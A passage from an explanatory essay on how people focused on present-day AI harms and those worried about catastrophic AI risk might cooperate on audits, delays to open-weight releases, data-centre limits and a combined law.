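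Outside audits also serve both camps, because an auditor with access to a model can test it for both bias and dangerous abilities. These tests need different experts, so the camps may compete for the auditor's time. Kapoor and Narayanan count auditing and transparency among the measures that people with opposing views of AI already support, but as of May 2026 they had not seen concrete federal action on them.

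Open weights are harder to agree on. Someone who fears the power of a few large companies may want them, and so may researchers who need to examine models without a company's permission. Someone who fears chemical attacks or escaping agents may want to prevent releases that nobody can undo. The camps are also divided internally, since a campaigner against AI-generated abuse images has a present-day reason to oppose open image models. A permanent ban would give one side nothing it wants, but both might accept a delay for testing. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. If open models are only months behind closed ones, a short delay would also be a small inconvenience to their users.

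Residents who want less pollution and people worried about catastrophe, who may want slower AI development, might both support limits on data centres, but they need different ones. Catalytic equipment or a move to another county could satisfy the residents of Southaven without slowing AI. A cap on the computing power used to train a model could slow AI while leaving the turbines running to serve existing products. A cap on electricity would affect both pollution and AI development, but less and less as each AI task takes less energy. It could also hold back the AI that defenders need, which would count against it for anyone who puts resilience first.

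The two camps would have to bargain over measures like these. One could support exhaust limits in return for the other's support for limits on training. Sætra and Danaher suggest a similar alliance to pass a law covering both kinds of risk while politicians are paying attention. Both measures would need to be in a single law, because a group that gets its own measure first has little reason to keep campaigning for the other group's.
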